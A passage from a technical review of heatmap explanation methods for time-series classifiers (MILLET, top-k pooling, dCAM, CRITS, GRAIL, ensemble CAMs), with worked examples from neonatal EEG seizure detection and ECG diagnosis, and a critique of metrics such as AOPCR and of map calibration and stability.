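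The choice of network affected the heatmaps far more than the pooling rule did. Going from the FCN to InceptionTime raised CAM's NDCG@n by 0.175, over twenty times the gain from MILLET on the FCN. Some of this probably reflects accuracy, which was 75.6% for the FCN with average pooling and 93.4% for InceptionTime, since a network that misses the altered stretch is less likely to highlight it. Conjunctive pooling raised the FCN's accuracy to 81.8%, so attention seems more useful for improving the FCN's classifications than its maps.

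A map can also mark the right place when the classification is wrong. The most accurate MILLET model correctly classified only 76% of the series with an added peak, and mistook most of the others for unaltered series. In some of these misclassified series, the map for the peak class was still positive at the peak. A seizure detector could miss a seizure in the same way if the rest of the window outweighed a few strong cells, but a map of *d*ᵢ would still show the reader where to look.

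Early and colleagues also tested MILLET on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection that includes ECGs, electricity use and outlines of leaves. The datasets have no labels for individual time steps, so only AOPCR is available. CAM averaged 5.71. MILLET averaged 6.00 when the best pooling rule was chosen separately for each network, and 5.76 with conjunctive pooling, the best single rule. On the FCN, conjunctive pooling scored 6.50, slightly below CAM's 6.53, while instance pooling scored 6.93.

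### Averaging only the strongest time steps

*Sea-Net*, from October 2026, reports a larger improvement from leaving most time steps out of the average. Its network calculates an evidence value *e*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*c*(*z*ᵢ) at each step, with separate attention weights for each class. The class score is the mean of the *m* largest values,

class score = (1/*m*) Σ *e*ᵢ, summed over the *m* largest *e*ᵢ for that class.

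This is called top-k pooling. In the main experiments, *m* is a tenth of the series length, so 101 of WebTraffic's 1,008 steps count towards each class score. If *m* is the full length, each class score is the average of the evidence over all steps.

Averaging only the highest values dilutes brief events less. In the earlier example of one cell at 6 among 52 neutral ones, averaging the top six cells instead of all 53 raises the seizure probability from 0.53 to 0.73. During training, only the selected steps receive a correction. The other steps can take any value below the selected ones without affecting the score, so a map of all the evidence values includes many that contributed nothing.

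On WebTraffic, the network reached an NDCG@n of 0.765 with 41,324 parameters, while a retrained MILLET model (InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling) reached 0.681 with 423,707 parameters. Both scores are means over several runs with a spread of about 0.013, so the difference is much larger than the variation between runs. The smaller network was also more accurate on WebTraffic (93.1% against 88.8%), but slightly less accurate than MILLET on the UCR datasets (81.0% against 82.7%).

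The two models differ in both their convolutional layers and their pooling, but other experiments isolate the effect of pooling. With the layers held fixed, switching from averaging to top-k pooling raised NDCG@n from 0.719 to 0.778 in one design and from 0.733 to 0.765 in another. NDCG@n was 0.722 when pooling kept all the time steps, 0.733 when it kept a quarter, 0.755 for a tenth and 0.715 for a twentieth. Most of these results come from single runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact best fraction.

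WebTraffic was also the dataset used to design the network, and it suits the method because the altered stretch covers about a sixth of a typical series, close to the tenth that the pooling keeps. In the Cork data, however, a seizure lasts more than three minutes on average, so it fills most of the windows it appears in. With top-k pooling, the 2017 detector would classify a window by its six highest cells. A single sharp wave can affect twelve cells, so one artefact could fill all six places and set off a false alarm. An engineer would need to keep a larger fraction of the cells, or require the selected cells to be far enough apart to cover different parts of the EEG.

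*Sea-Net* also includes an FCN with conjunctive pooling, which scored 0.533. Early and colleagues got almost exactly the same score from CAM on the FCN, despite using a different pooling rule and training procedure.

### Why one model's AOPCR rose fivefold

*Sea-Net* trained the same MILLET model in two ways and measured its maps with the same code on the same data.

| Training procedure | AOPCR | NDCG@n | Accuracy |
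|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 passes through the data, early stopping, label smoothing | 2.457 | 0.681 | 88.8% |
| MILLET's original procedure, 1,500 passes | 12.060 | 0.643 | 91.8% |

With the original procedure, the ranking was slightly worse when measured against the known time steps, even though AOPCR was 4.9 times higher. A difference that large would normally suggest much better explanations.

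AOPCR is in units of the class score, which has no fixed scale. Multiplying every class score by five multiplies AOPCR by five but leaves the ranking unchanged. Training tends to increase the scale, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others. With two classes, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a margin of 5 gives 0.007. *Sea-Net* therefore attributes the higher AOPCR to longer training.

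Label smoothing may explain as much of the difference as the length of training does. It replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a lower one, here about 88%, and divides the remainder among the other nine classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.2, and a larger lead increases it. Without smoothing, a larger lead always reduces the loss. The two procedures differ in both smoothing and training length, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but either way AOPCR changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ranking.

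AOPCR values from different papers therefore can't be compared. Comparing them between models with the same training, as *Sea-Net* does, also looks doubtful, because different architectures can end up with different score scales after identical training. In its main comparison, the FCN had the highest AOPCR (3.826) and the lowest NDCG@n of the models trained with the shared procedure. The same problem affects a trade-off that Early and colleagues describe, in which more complex networks classify better but have less faithful maps, because they measured it by comparing AOPCR between networks. Dividing each fall in class score by the original score, or by the typical spread of scores, would remove much of the problem.

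The scale also changes the colours of a softmax heatmap. Evidence differences of 0.75 and −0.75 appear as 0.68 and 0.32, but if they are multiplied by five, they appear as 0.98 and 0.02. Two detectors that rank every cell identically can therefore produce maps with different contrast, and the detector with the starker map may simply have trained for longer.

### Finer outputs and finer labels

Some networks produce a value for every sample of the recording, which seems to solve the problem of coarse labels. *U-Sleep* (Perslev, Darkner and colleagues, 2021) describes a fully convolutional network that assigns sleep stages from one EEG channel and one channel of eye movements. The first half of the network shortens the signal in steps, and the second half expands it again to 128 positions a second, each with a score for wakefulness and for each of four sleep stages. The final layers average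 these scores over a chosen interval and convert the averages to probabilities. On two datasets, each scored by five experts, the network agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as the best expert did.

The network still trains on the usual expert labels, one per 30-second segment of sleep, so each label covers 3,840 positions. Perslev and colleagues point out that shuffling the scores within a segment would leave training unchanged. They argue that the scores probably follow the true stage anyway, because the boundaries between segments are largely arbitrary and the network has to classify well wherever they fall. This is a reasonable argument against scores that depend on the boundaries, but a weaker one against scores that are blurred or a few seconds late, since neither blurring nor a short delay would change a 30-second average much. Each score also depends on up to 13.5 minutes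 of signal, so producing 128 scores a second doesn't make them precise to 1/128 of a second.

The fast scores are hard to check directly, because there are no expert labels at that rate and a sleep stage is a pattern over many seconds. Perslev and colleagues checked them indirectly. They counted rapid changes of stage in 25 healthy people and 55 patients with sleep apnoea, in which pauses in breathing repeatedly wake the sleeper, and trained a classifier to separate the groups. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, rose from 0.60 with two stages a minute to 0.94 with 1,280 a minute.

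So the fast scores contain information that the slow ones lack, but the experiment doesn't show that the stage assigned to each second is correct. The two groups also come from separate datasets, and the network combined votes from 24 channel pairs for the healthy people and 16 for the patients. This difference might affect how often the stage appears to change. Experts could check the fast scores more directly by scoring some recordings in shorter segments, such as five seconds.

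Seizure labels are better suited to a direct check because they give the start and end of each seizure. An engineer could even train the Cork detector on every cell separately. With a label *y*ᵢ for each cell, the derivative of the loss becomes

∂*L*/∂*d*ᵢ = (σ(*d*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)/*n*,

which differs from cell to cell, so each cell gets its own correction.

Training every cell separately amounts to training a detector on 1.5-second windows, so the detector can't use the repetition and change over several seconds that define a seizure. A compromise is to add the two losses together, with a small weight on the per-cell loss.

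### What calibrated cells would require

In a calibrated heatmap, about 80% of the cells with a value of 0.8 fall within a seizure. In principle, checking this only requires running the detector on babies it was not trained on, grouping the cells by value, and calculating the share of each group that falls within a seizure.

This requires strong labels, but O'Shea and colleagues note that a channel without one may still contain the seizure, so an engineer shouldn't count its cells as background. It would be safer to take background cells only from times when no channel has a seizure, and to report the unlabelled channels separately. The Helsinki recordings would be a good starting point because their strong labels are public and 39 of the 79 babies had seizures. The engineer would also need a rule for cells that straddle the start or end of a seizure, where a second or two of uncertainty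 in the label can change whether the cell counts as correct.

Calibration also depends on how common seizures are. In the Cork recordings they take up about 9% of the time, and less in channels that some seizures don't reach. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of seizure and background examples outputs a probability of 0.73, which is calibrated for that balanced data. Where seizures take up 9% of the time, the same evidence corresponds to a probability of only 0.21. A map calibrated on babies who all had seizures would therefore overestimate the probability of seizure on a ward where most babies have none.

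Overconfident cells are fairly easy to correct on average. The engineer replaces σ(*d*ᵢ) with σ(*αd*ᵢ + *γ*) and chooses the constants *α* and *γ* to fit the labels of a separate group of babies. In the earlier example of five independent stretches, *α* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0 would turn the displayed 0.97 back into 0.67. But one pair of constants can't suit every window, because the right *α* depends on how much of the window contains the evidence.

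A test of a map has to measure how well its values separate seizure from background, as well as how well they are calibrated. If 9% of all cells lie in seizures, a map that shows 0.09 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show a clinician where the seizures are. The correction doesn't change the detector's decision, so a cell whose displayed value drops from 0.97 to 0.67 still adds the same amount to the score difference.

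## Patterns that a map over time cannot show

Even a faithful, correctly placed and well-calibrated heatmap gives only one number for each moment. The number can show where the network found evidence for a seizure, but not whether that evidence was, for example, the frequency of a rhythm, the length of a burst or the shape of a single wave. A reader can guess from the trace under the colour, but the network may have used a different property of the same stretch.

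### Rhythm and frequency

If an EEG channel has a perfectly regular rhythm of two waves a second and is sampled 32 times a second, each wave lasts 16 samples, so shifting the trace by 16 samples leaves it unchanged. In the 2017 Cork detector, that shift moves the final maps by exactly four cells. The heatmap must therefore repeat every four cells, giving every wave the same colours. A faster or slower rhythm could produce an equally warm band. The map doesn't show the frequency of the rhythm, or whether the network responded to frequency or to the height or sharpness of the waves.

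A latent feature is a property of a whole series, such as its frequency, that has no value at any single time step. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, tested whether standard explanation methods can reveal such features. A longer study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), extended the work to ten experiments on artificial series built from sine waves. In four experiments, the class depended on whether the series contained a short planted shape. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the main wave. The explanation methods included Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but not CAM.

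An ordinary convolutional network classified the frequency and phase series with 96% accuracy and the amplitude series with 99.8%, but the planted shapes with only 62%. The study found that the maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent feature (frequency, phase or amplitude), even though the network was much more accurate on those series.

Better explanation methods could fix only part of this problem. If a series is one continuous sine wave and its class depends on the frequency, no stretch is more relevant than another, so the correct map is flat. A flat map can also come from a network that has learned nothing, or from an explanation method that doesn't work.

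*What about the Latent Space?* recommends comparing maps from several methods. If the maps highlight one segment, the network probably relies on a local shape. If they make no sense, the next step is a counterfactual explanation, a similar series from the other class to compare with the original. In the amplitude and phase experiments, a counterfactual method called Native Guide correctly showed the difference between the classes.

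Another recommendation is to calculate the suspected features first and train the network on those, so that the scores apply to frequency bands instead of moments. For seizure detection, this is closer to the older support vector machine, which used hand-designed features. The explanation would be in terms of frequencies, but the network might lose some of the accuracy gained from using the raw signal.

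### Duration and change

By definition, a seizure must last at least ten seconds and evolve, so neither a 1.5-second cell nor an eight-second window is long enough to show that a stretch of EEG meets the definition. Running the 2017 network over a longer recording produces runs of warm cells, but because the cells overlap, a run can be longer than the burst that caused it. A burst of 8.5 seconds can affect 80 cells, which take up ten seconds of the map, so a burst too short to count as a seizure could appear long enough. Counting only the warmest cells would shorten the run, but its length would then depend on the chosen cut-off.

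Evolution is harder to show. Waves that slow from three a second to one and a half may keep every cell warm, but so may a rhythm that never changes, which the definition excludes. The 2017 network doesn't compare the beginning of a rhythm with its end, so no display could show it checking for evolution. Each cell depends only on its own 1.5 seconds of signal, and the mean over the cells is the same in any order. If the stretches of a slowing rhythm came in reverse order, so that it sped up, the score would hardly change.

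In the later Cork networks, a cell covers more than four seconds and could respond to some change in the rhythm. But the map reduces that response to one number, which doesn't show whether the waves slowed down, grew or changed shape.

### Intervals and missing waves

Some ECG diagnoses depend on how events relate to each other. In atrial fibrillation, disorganised electrical activity in the heart's upper chambers makes the heartbeat irregular. Suppose four beats come at 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5 seconds. The intervals of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.1 seconds correspond to unremarkable heart rates of 75, 100 and 55 beats a minute. The heartbeat is irregular because the intervals differ. A map could colour the beats, the gaps or the whole stretch, but none of these would show that the timing was irregular.

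Atrial fibrillation also removes the P wave, the small wave that normally comes before the main spike of each beat. Unlike irregular timing, a missing P wave has a location, so a map could colour the almost flat stretch where the wave should have been. But a cell may also cover the start of the next spike, so the colour wouldn't show whether the network had used the missing wave or the spike.

Deletion tests can fail here too. If a researcher replaces a flat stretch with a flat line, neither the input nor the class score changes, so the decisive stretch appears irrelevant. A proper test would insert a P wave. The underlying difficulty, which Rezaei and Liu (2024) describe in *Explanation Space*, is that most explanation methods need a baseline value to represent the absence of any feature. Black pixels often serve this purpose in images, but time series have no clear equivalent.

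A counterfactual could show what is missing. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* presents CELT, a method that switches the classifier to a chosen class by editing as few short segments of a series as possible while keeping the series realistic. If an ECG lacks a P wave, the edited version might contain one, which a cardiologist would recognise at once. CELT's short edits seem less suitable for rhythms, because changing a rhythm's frequency means altering every cycle.

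### Artefacts with the rhythm of a seizure

A newborn's heart beats two or three times a second, and newborns breathe about once every one or two seconds. Both rates are within the range of seizure rhythms. If an electrode picks up the pulse, the map may colour every beat as it would the waves of a seizure.

It may not even be possible to tell which of the two the network detected. A filter that responds to slow, regular waves responds to them whether they come from the brain or from an artery, and the network may have no other filter that separates the two sources. Clinicians use additional evidence, such as whether the EEG waves are synchronized with the ECG. The 2017 detector receives one EEG channel and no ECG, so it cannot make this comparison.

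An engineer with a simultaneous ECG could average the EEG around each heartbeat, subtract the resulting pulse waveform and run the detector again. If the seizure score fell sharply, the alarm had depended on the pulse. The map would help only in choosing which stretch to test.

### Adding the channel with dCAM

An artefact may appear only at an electrode near an artery, so knowing the channel can help to identify it. However, an ordinary multichannel network combines its channels in the first layer, so its CAM has one value per time step for all channels together.

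Scoring every channel at every time step doesn't necessarily solve this. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) found that such maps were generally unreliable, mainly because they mixed up the importance of time steps with the importance of channels. Scoring the time steps first and the channels second improved the maps substantially.

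The 2020 Cork detector avoids the problem by running the same filters over each channel separately. This gives each channel its own map, but no filter can respond to a relation between channels, such as an EEG wave that coincides with a heartbeat. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, designed a method that allows both:

1. Arrange the channels in rotated orders. For channels A, B and C, the rows are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each channel occupies each position once.
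2. Train a network whose first filters span a whole row and can therefore combine channels. Its CAM has one series of values per row. A high value shows that an arrangement matters, but not which channel is responsible.
3. To explain a recording, shuffle the channels into many random starting orders, build the rotated rows for each, and run the trained network on them. Boniol and colleagues used 100 orders.
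4. For each channel, position and time step, average the CAM values of the rows in which the channel held that position.
5. At each time step, calculate the variance of a channel's averages across positions, and multiply it by the overall average for that time step.

For example, suppose that at some moment the CAM is 6 for every row that starts with A and 0 for every other row. The starting order ABC gives a 6 only in the row ABC, so A in first place and B in second place look equally responsible. Adding the starting order ACB separates them:

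| Channel | Average in first position | In second | In third | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The variances identify A because moving it changes the CAM the most, whereas the means can't distinguish the channels because every row contains all three. Multiplying each variance by the overall average of 2 gives A a dCAM value of 16 and B and C values of 4 each, although B and C play no part. Their values shrink quickly relative to A's as channels are added. In the same situation with eight channels, A's value would be 49 times that of each other channel.

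Boniol and colleagues tested the method on artificial series with patterns planted in two random channels. In the first task, only one class contained the patterns. In the second, both classes contained them, but they occurred at the same time in only one class. The results below are for series with ten channels. The map score is the AUPRC against the planted patterns, and a random map scores 0.02.

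| Network and map | Accuracy, first task | Map score, first task | Accuracy, second task | Map score, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels combined, CAM | 95% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.03 |
| Channels separate, one CAM each | 100% | 0.92 | 53% | 0.03 |
| Rotated channels, dCAM | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.43 |

The network that processed channels separately gave by far the best map when each pattern was evidence on its own. When the timing between channels mattered, it did little better than guessing, and only the rotated design worked well. With 40 channels, however, the rotated design's accuracy on the timing task fell to 58%, and its map score fell to 0.05. An eight-channel EEG has far fewer channels than that.

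dCAM can therefore mark the parts of a relation between channels. If a detector received the ECG as an extra channel, dCAM might highlight a pulse artefact in both the EEG and the ECG. But the reader would have to work out that the coincidence mattered, since the map shows only two warm patches. The method doesn't name a frequency or measure a duration. Its values also don't add up to the class score, and a variance has no sign, so it cannot show that one channel favours a seizure while another counts against it.

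### Exact weights for each sample with CRITS

In *CRITS*, Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that provides exact weights for individual samples. It has one convolutional layer, then global max pooling, which keeps only the highest value from each filter. Several fully connected layers with ReLUs then produce the score.

For any one recording, once it is clear which ReLUs output zero, the fully connected layers reduce to a weighted sum. Max pooling also identifies the position at which each filter matched best, so the software can place the filter's weights there, multiply them by the filter's weight in the sum and add up the results. The score before the sigmoid is then

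*z* = Σₜ *w*ₜ*x*ₜ + *b*,

where *x*ₜ is the sample at time *t*, *w*ₜ its weight for this recording and *b* a constant. With several channels, the sum runs over those as well. The contributions *w*ₜ*x*ₜ therefore add up exactly at the level of samples, which the Cork detector's contributions do not.

An exact contribution is not the same as the effect of deleting a sample, because the deletion can switch a ReLU to zero and so change the weights of the remaining samples. This may be one reason the exact weights did not always perform best in tests. Kuratomi and colleagues used six datasets, including two of EEG and one of heart sounds. They altered the samples that each explanation method ranked as relevant and measured the change in the predicted probability. When they replaced values with zeros or inverted them, altering the samples ranked by CRITS's own weights produced the largest change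 on four datasets. When they replaced stretches with their mean, the weights came last on three, behind approximate methods applied to the same network. CRITS classified about as well as ROCKET, a strong standard method, with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.85 on one of the EEG datasets.

Max pooling makes the network poorly suited to detecting rhythm and duration. A filter has the same maximum for one sharp wave as for ten seconds of identical waves, and the map marks only one of the waves. The two classes in the other EEG dataset are long and short eye blinks. The network classified them perfectly with filters that cover 30 of the 510 time steps, even though max pooling discards the distance between the places where the filters respond. Unless a whole blink fits into 30 steps, the network must be using a local sign of duration, such as a slower rise. A reader who saw colour on a long blink could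 easily conclude that the network had measured its length.

A missing P wave is also a problem for CRITS, because the contribution *w*ₜ*x*ₜ is zero wherever the normalised signal is zero. CRITS is slightly more informative than a CAM about artefacts, because its weights trace the waveform the score is sensitive to, and an expert might recognise that shape as a pulse.

### Named regions with GRAIL

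*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces time steps with regions that cardiologists already use. It divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex (the main spike), the T wave (the recovery after it) and the flat background. It describes each region with named features, such as level, slope and peak height.

GRAIL measures a region's contribution by replacing it and observing how the model's output changes. A statistical model generates a plausible replacement, by default with features drawn from normal beats, because a flat line would be unrealistic. The software starts with every region replaced and restores the real ones in many different orders. A region's score is the average change in the log-odds when its real features are restored. The scores add up to the difference between the log-odds for the real beat and for the fully replaced one.

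In one example, the network identified a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The QRS complex added 5.70 to the log-odds, of which 4.16 came from its unusually high level. This explanation identifies a property of the wave as well as its location. However, GRAIL can identify only the features on its list. Premature ventricular contractions typically have a wide QRS complex, but the list used here omits width, which a separate clinical list includes. Any credit not assigned to the listed features goes into an unnamed remainder. On recordings from engine sensors, the listed features received only 18% of the credit under the default settings.

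Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness by the correlation between each region's score and the change in the model's output when they removed that region. On 100 heartbeats with cardiologists' annotations, GRAIL scored 0.83 and the best of twelve other methods scored 0.66. But they removed the regions with GRAIL's own generator. When they used a neutral replacement instead, GRAIL scored 0.37 and the best alternative scored 0.52. They state that GRAIL still scores highest on real data under the other methods' kind of removal, which their own results do not support. GRAIL's score in the first test also depended on the annotations, and fell from 0.83 to 0.50 when the software had to find the regions itself.

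GRAIL can also score evidence that isn't in the recording. For a network that used ECGs, age and sex to detect left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had the largest score in 25 of 40 cases. A map over time can't show age, so it could highlight the QRS complex correctly and still leave out the main reason for the diagnosis.

Taking replacements from normal beats works well for a missing P wave, because the comparison beat should contain one. But annotators cannot outline a wave that isn't there. The segment where it should be would probably count as background, and GRAIL would score that segment without indicating that a P wave is missing. Irregular intervals between beats cannot be covered yet, because the ECG tests use explanations of one beat at a time.

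Frequency is more promising, because one of GRAIL's feature lists describes the energy in separate frequency bands. On heartbeats, a version with fixed bands had a faithfulness of 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the default in the same experiment. To explain duration and evolution, someone would have to define regions for the beginning, middle and end of a seizure, and features such as the frequency in each. Artefacts would need their own labelled regions. An EEG has no standard sequence of waves like that of a heartbeat, so defining these regions and features would take much more work than adapting the software. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help clinicians, and plan a user study next.

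### The case against one score per time step

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that standard importance scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model's behaviour globally, meaning over many inputs instead of one. The paper is about forecasting, but its examples are simple enough to apply more widely.

In each example, a model predicts the value that follows two past values, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The two are correlated because *x*₂ partly depends on *x*₁. Model 1 uses only *x*₂, and model 2 uses both. A faithful method should give *x*₁ a score of zero for model 1 and a higher score for model 2. Model 3 is model 1 plus a term that is zero whenever *x*₂ is an exact multiple of *x*₁. If *x*₂ is an exact multiple of *x*₁ in all real data, models 1 and 3 always make the same predictions, and by the paper's criterion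 *x*₁ should score zero for both.

| Method | Score of *x*₁, model 1 (should be 0) | Model 2 (should be above 0) | Model 3 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only Dynamask gets all three right, and only if 0.01 counts as detecting the influence of *x*₁. The same value counted as a false detection for another method on model 1. The results also contradict the paper's proof that SHAP gives *x*₁ a nonzero score in a case like model 1, since KernelSHAP gave it zero.

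Whether a nonzero score for model 3 is a mistake depends on the question being asked. The formula contains *x*₁, and a faulty sensor that changed *x*₁ alone would change the prediction. That is useful to know for a monitor whose electrodes can come loose.

The Cork heatmap also fails the requirement that models with the same predictions get the same scores, since a displaced filter moves the map but barely changes the prediction. A second requirement, that an input gets zero if it adds nothing once all the others are known, causes more trouble for rhythms. In the example with model 3, each value determines the other exactly, so both should get zero, although the paper keeps a link from *x*₂ to the prediction. In a perfectly regular rhythm, each wave follows from the rest, so every wave would also get zero, even if the rhythm was the whole reason for the alarm.

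The paper gives two different explanations for the failures. Its abstract attributes them to how existing methods calculate scores, not to the use of single numbers. A later section attributes them to the use of a single number, which cannot show which other variables an influence depends on. The second explanation fits irregular heartbeats better, since the significance of one interval depends on the others.

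The proposed replacement is a table with an entry for each combination of input channel, past time step and predicted variable. The paper leaves open how to calculate entries that meet both requirements. A seizure detector has only one output, the score difference, so its table would have one number per channel and time step, like an ordinary multichannel heatmap. It would have no entries for pairs of inputs, so it could not represent the interval between two heartbeats.

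## What heatmaps have shown in ECG and EEG studies

In ECG and EEG studies, heatmaps have mostly highlighted signs that doctors already look for, and no study covered here used one to find a new sign that was then confirmed in other patients. A heatmap can also change when the same network is retrained. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) trained a fully convolutional network repeatedly on the same heartbeats. On average, two of the maps shared only 57% of their five highest-scoring time steps.

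### Maps of selected recordings

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, often raises the ST segment, the part of the ECG between the QRS complex and the T wave. In *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks*, Strodthoff and Strodthoff (2018) used 127 ECGs from infarction patients and 80 from healthy people. They cut the recordings into eight-channel, four-second windows and trained networks that end in global average pooling. An ensemble of five networks detected 93.3% of the infarctions and correctly classified 89.7% of the healthy recordings.

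This architecture allows a CAM, but they used gradient × input, which multiplies each sample by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that sample. Unlike a CAM of this network, gradient × input gives each channel its own values.

Strodthoff and Strodthoff looked through recordings made shortly after an infarction, picked the most typical pattern by eye, and printed one network's heatmaps for two ECGs. At three marked positions, a raised ST segment counted towards infarction. In a channel without the elevation, the same part of the beat counted against infarction. At two other positions, stretches around the T wave also counted against infarction, which they could not explain. They report reasonable consistency between patients but give no figures for it.

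They also caution that the colour may not fall on the ST segment even when the network uses it. To recognise a raised segment, a network has to compare the signal before and after the QRS complex, so much of the attribution may fall on the complex. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the maps hard to prove wrong, because colour either on the ST segment or next to it counts as agreement.

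Nejedly, Kremen and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Graphoelements and Convolutional Neural Networks with Long Short Term Memory*, used EEG from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. Their network classifies three-second segments as normal, pathological or artefact. They trained it on 11 patients at a Czech hospital and tested it on 75,747 segments from 25 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Its average F1 score was 0.80, close to the 0.81 of their earlier convolutional network.

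Their heatmap comes from a recurrent layer, which processes the segment in order and retains information from earlier steps. The network outputs a probability for each class at every step, and the output at the last step determines the classification. Each value on the map is therefore roughly the class probability the network would output if the segment ended there, whereas a CAM value is one timestep's contribution to the final class score.

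In one of the four printed examples, the map switches to pathological at about 1.5 seconds, where the EEG contains an epileptic spike, and to artefact at 2.5 seconds, where it contains noise. The network's final classification was artefact, although experts had labelled the segment pathological. The map usefully shows that the network detected the spike before the noise changed its output. Nejedly and colleagues describe the highlighted waveforms as those that contribute most to the final classification, but in this example the highlighted spike did not determine it.

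### Why retraining can change the map

Training starts from random weights and usually uses the examples in random order, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks that rely on different evidence. Suppose every infarction heartbeat in the training data has both a steep early rise and a late peak. One network might give the rise an evidence difference of 6 and the peak 0, while another does the reverse. Both networks would have the same training loss, and each map would be faithful to its own network, but the two maps would highlight different parts of the beat.

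Strodthoff and Strodthoff found that heatmaps differed between networks that varied only in their random starting weights. Some maps differed qualitatively as well as quantitatively, but all highlighted the raised ST segment. A feature highlighted in every run is at least a stable result of the data and the architecture.

Training a network on another task first can also change its heatmap. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* (2026) measured the relevance of each part of the heartbeat in networks that detect atrial fibrillation. The median relevance of the R peak, the tip of the QRS complex, was 5.35 in one original network and 13.12 in a version first trained on a heart-rhythm task.

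### Averaging the maps of ten networks

Wickstrøm and colleagues used disagreement between networks as a measure of uncertainty. They trained ten copies of the fully convolutional network of Wang and colleagues from different random starts and calculated a CAM for each. They set negative values to zero and applied min-max scaling, so that every map ran from 0 to 1. If *r*ₘ(*t*) is the scaled value from network *m* at time *t*, and *M* is the number of networks, the ensemble's map and its uncertainty are

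*μ*(*t*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *r*ₘ(*t*) and *σ*(*t*) = √(Σₘ (*r*ₘ(*t*) − *μ*(*t*))² / (*M* − 1)).

They then filtered out the uncertain time steps by setting the mean to zero wherever *σ*(*t*) was at or above its average over the whole recording. An invented example with three networks and four time steps shows the effect.

| Time step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | After filtering |
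|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The threshold is 0.16. As intended, the filter removes step 3, which only one network scored highly. But it also removes step 2, which all three networks scored at half the maximum or more. Quiet stretches make this worse by lowering the average, and six more steps like step 4 would reduce the threshold to 0.06. At least one step always fails, even if the networks agree almost perfectly, because the standard deviations can't all be below their own average. A zero on the filtered map can mean either that the networks disagreed or that they all scored the step as irrelevant.

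Min-max scaling each map before averaging also gives a network with weak evidence as much weight as one with strong evidence, so the result is no longer the ensemble's own CAM. If an ensemble averages its members' class scores, the average of their unscaled CAMs is exactly the ensemble's CAM. An engineer could compute this CAM for ten Cork detectors by averaging *d*ᵢ.

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how consistent heatmaps are across retrained models. They took the highest-scoring time steps from two retrained models and calculated the share they had in common. They did this for ten single networks and ten ensembles, using a synthetic dataset and ECG200, which contains 100 heartbeats for training and 100 for testing. Each heartbeat spans 96 time steps and is either normal or from an infarction.

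| Highest time steps compared | Synthetic, single | Synthetic, ensemble | ECG200, single | ECG200, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Two random choices of five steps from 96 would overlap by about 5%, so the single networks agree far more than chance would produce. Their agreement may be slightly lower than the table shows, because the printed formula also compares each model with itself. As written, that formula can never give less than 1, so the reported values must come from a different calculation. If they are averages over all pairs, including each model with itself, the agreement between different single networks on ECG200 was 0.52.

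The measure doesn't distinguish a small shift from a different explanation. If the five highest steps form one block and retraining moves it by two steps, the overlap is only 0.60, though the shift hardly matters to a reader. An average near 0.57 could also arise if a little over half of the pairs agreed perfectly and the rest highlighted different parts of the beat.

Ensembles agree better largely because averaging cancels random differences. If ten maps vary independently, their average has about a third of the standard deviation of a single map. Averaging reduces this variation even if all ten maps contain the same mistake, so agreement after retraining doesn't show that a map is correct.

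The synthetic data allow a separate check of whether the maps are correct. Each series is a noisy wave of 250 steps with an upward or downward spike. Nine steps count as relevant, including two on each side of the spike. On average, the nine highest steps of a map included 70.3% of the relevant steps for a single network and 73.6% for an ensemble, so averaging removed only about a ninth of the misses. Many of the remaining misses may be harmless, because the networks highlighted the steps beside the spike less often than the spike itself.

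The ten networks could share errors. All of them pad the signal with zeros, and Early and colleagues found that this padding biases maps from the same architecture towards the ends of the series. If all ten maps had this bias, the filter would treat it as certain.

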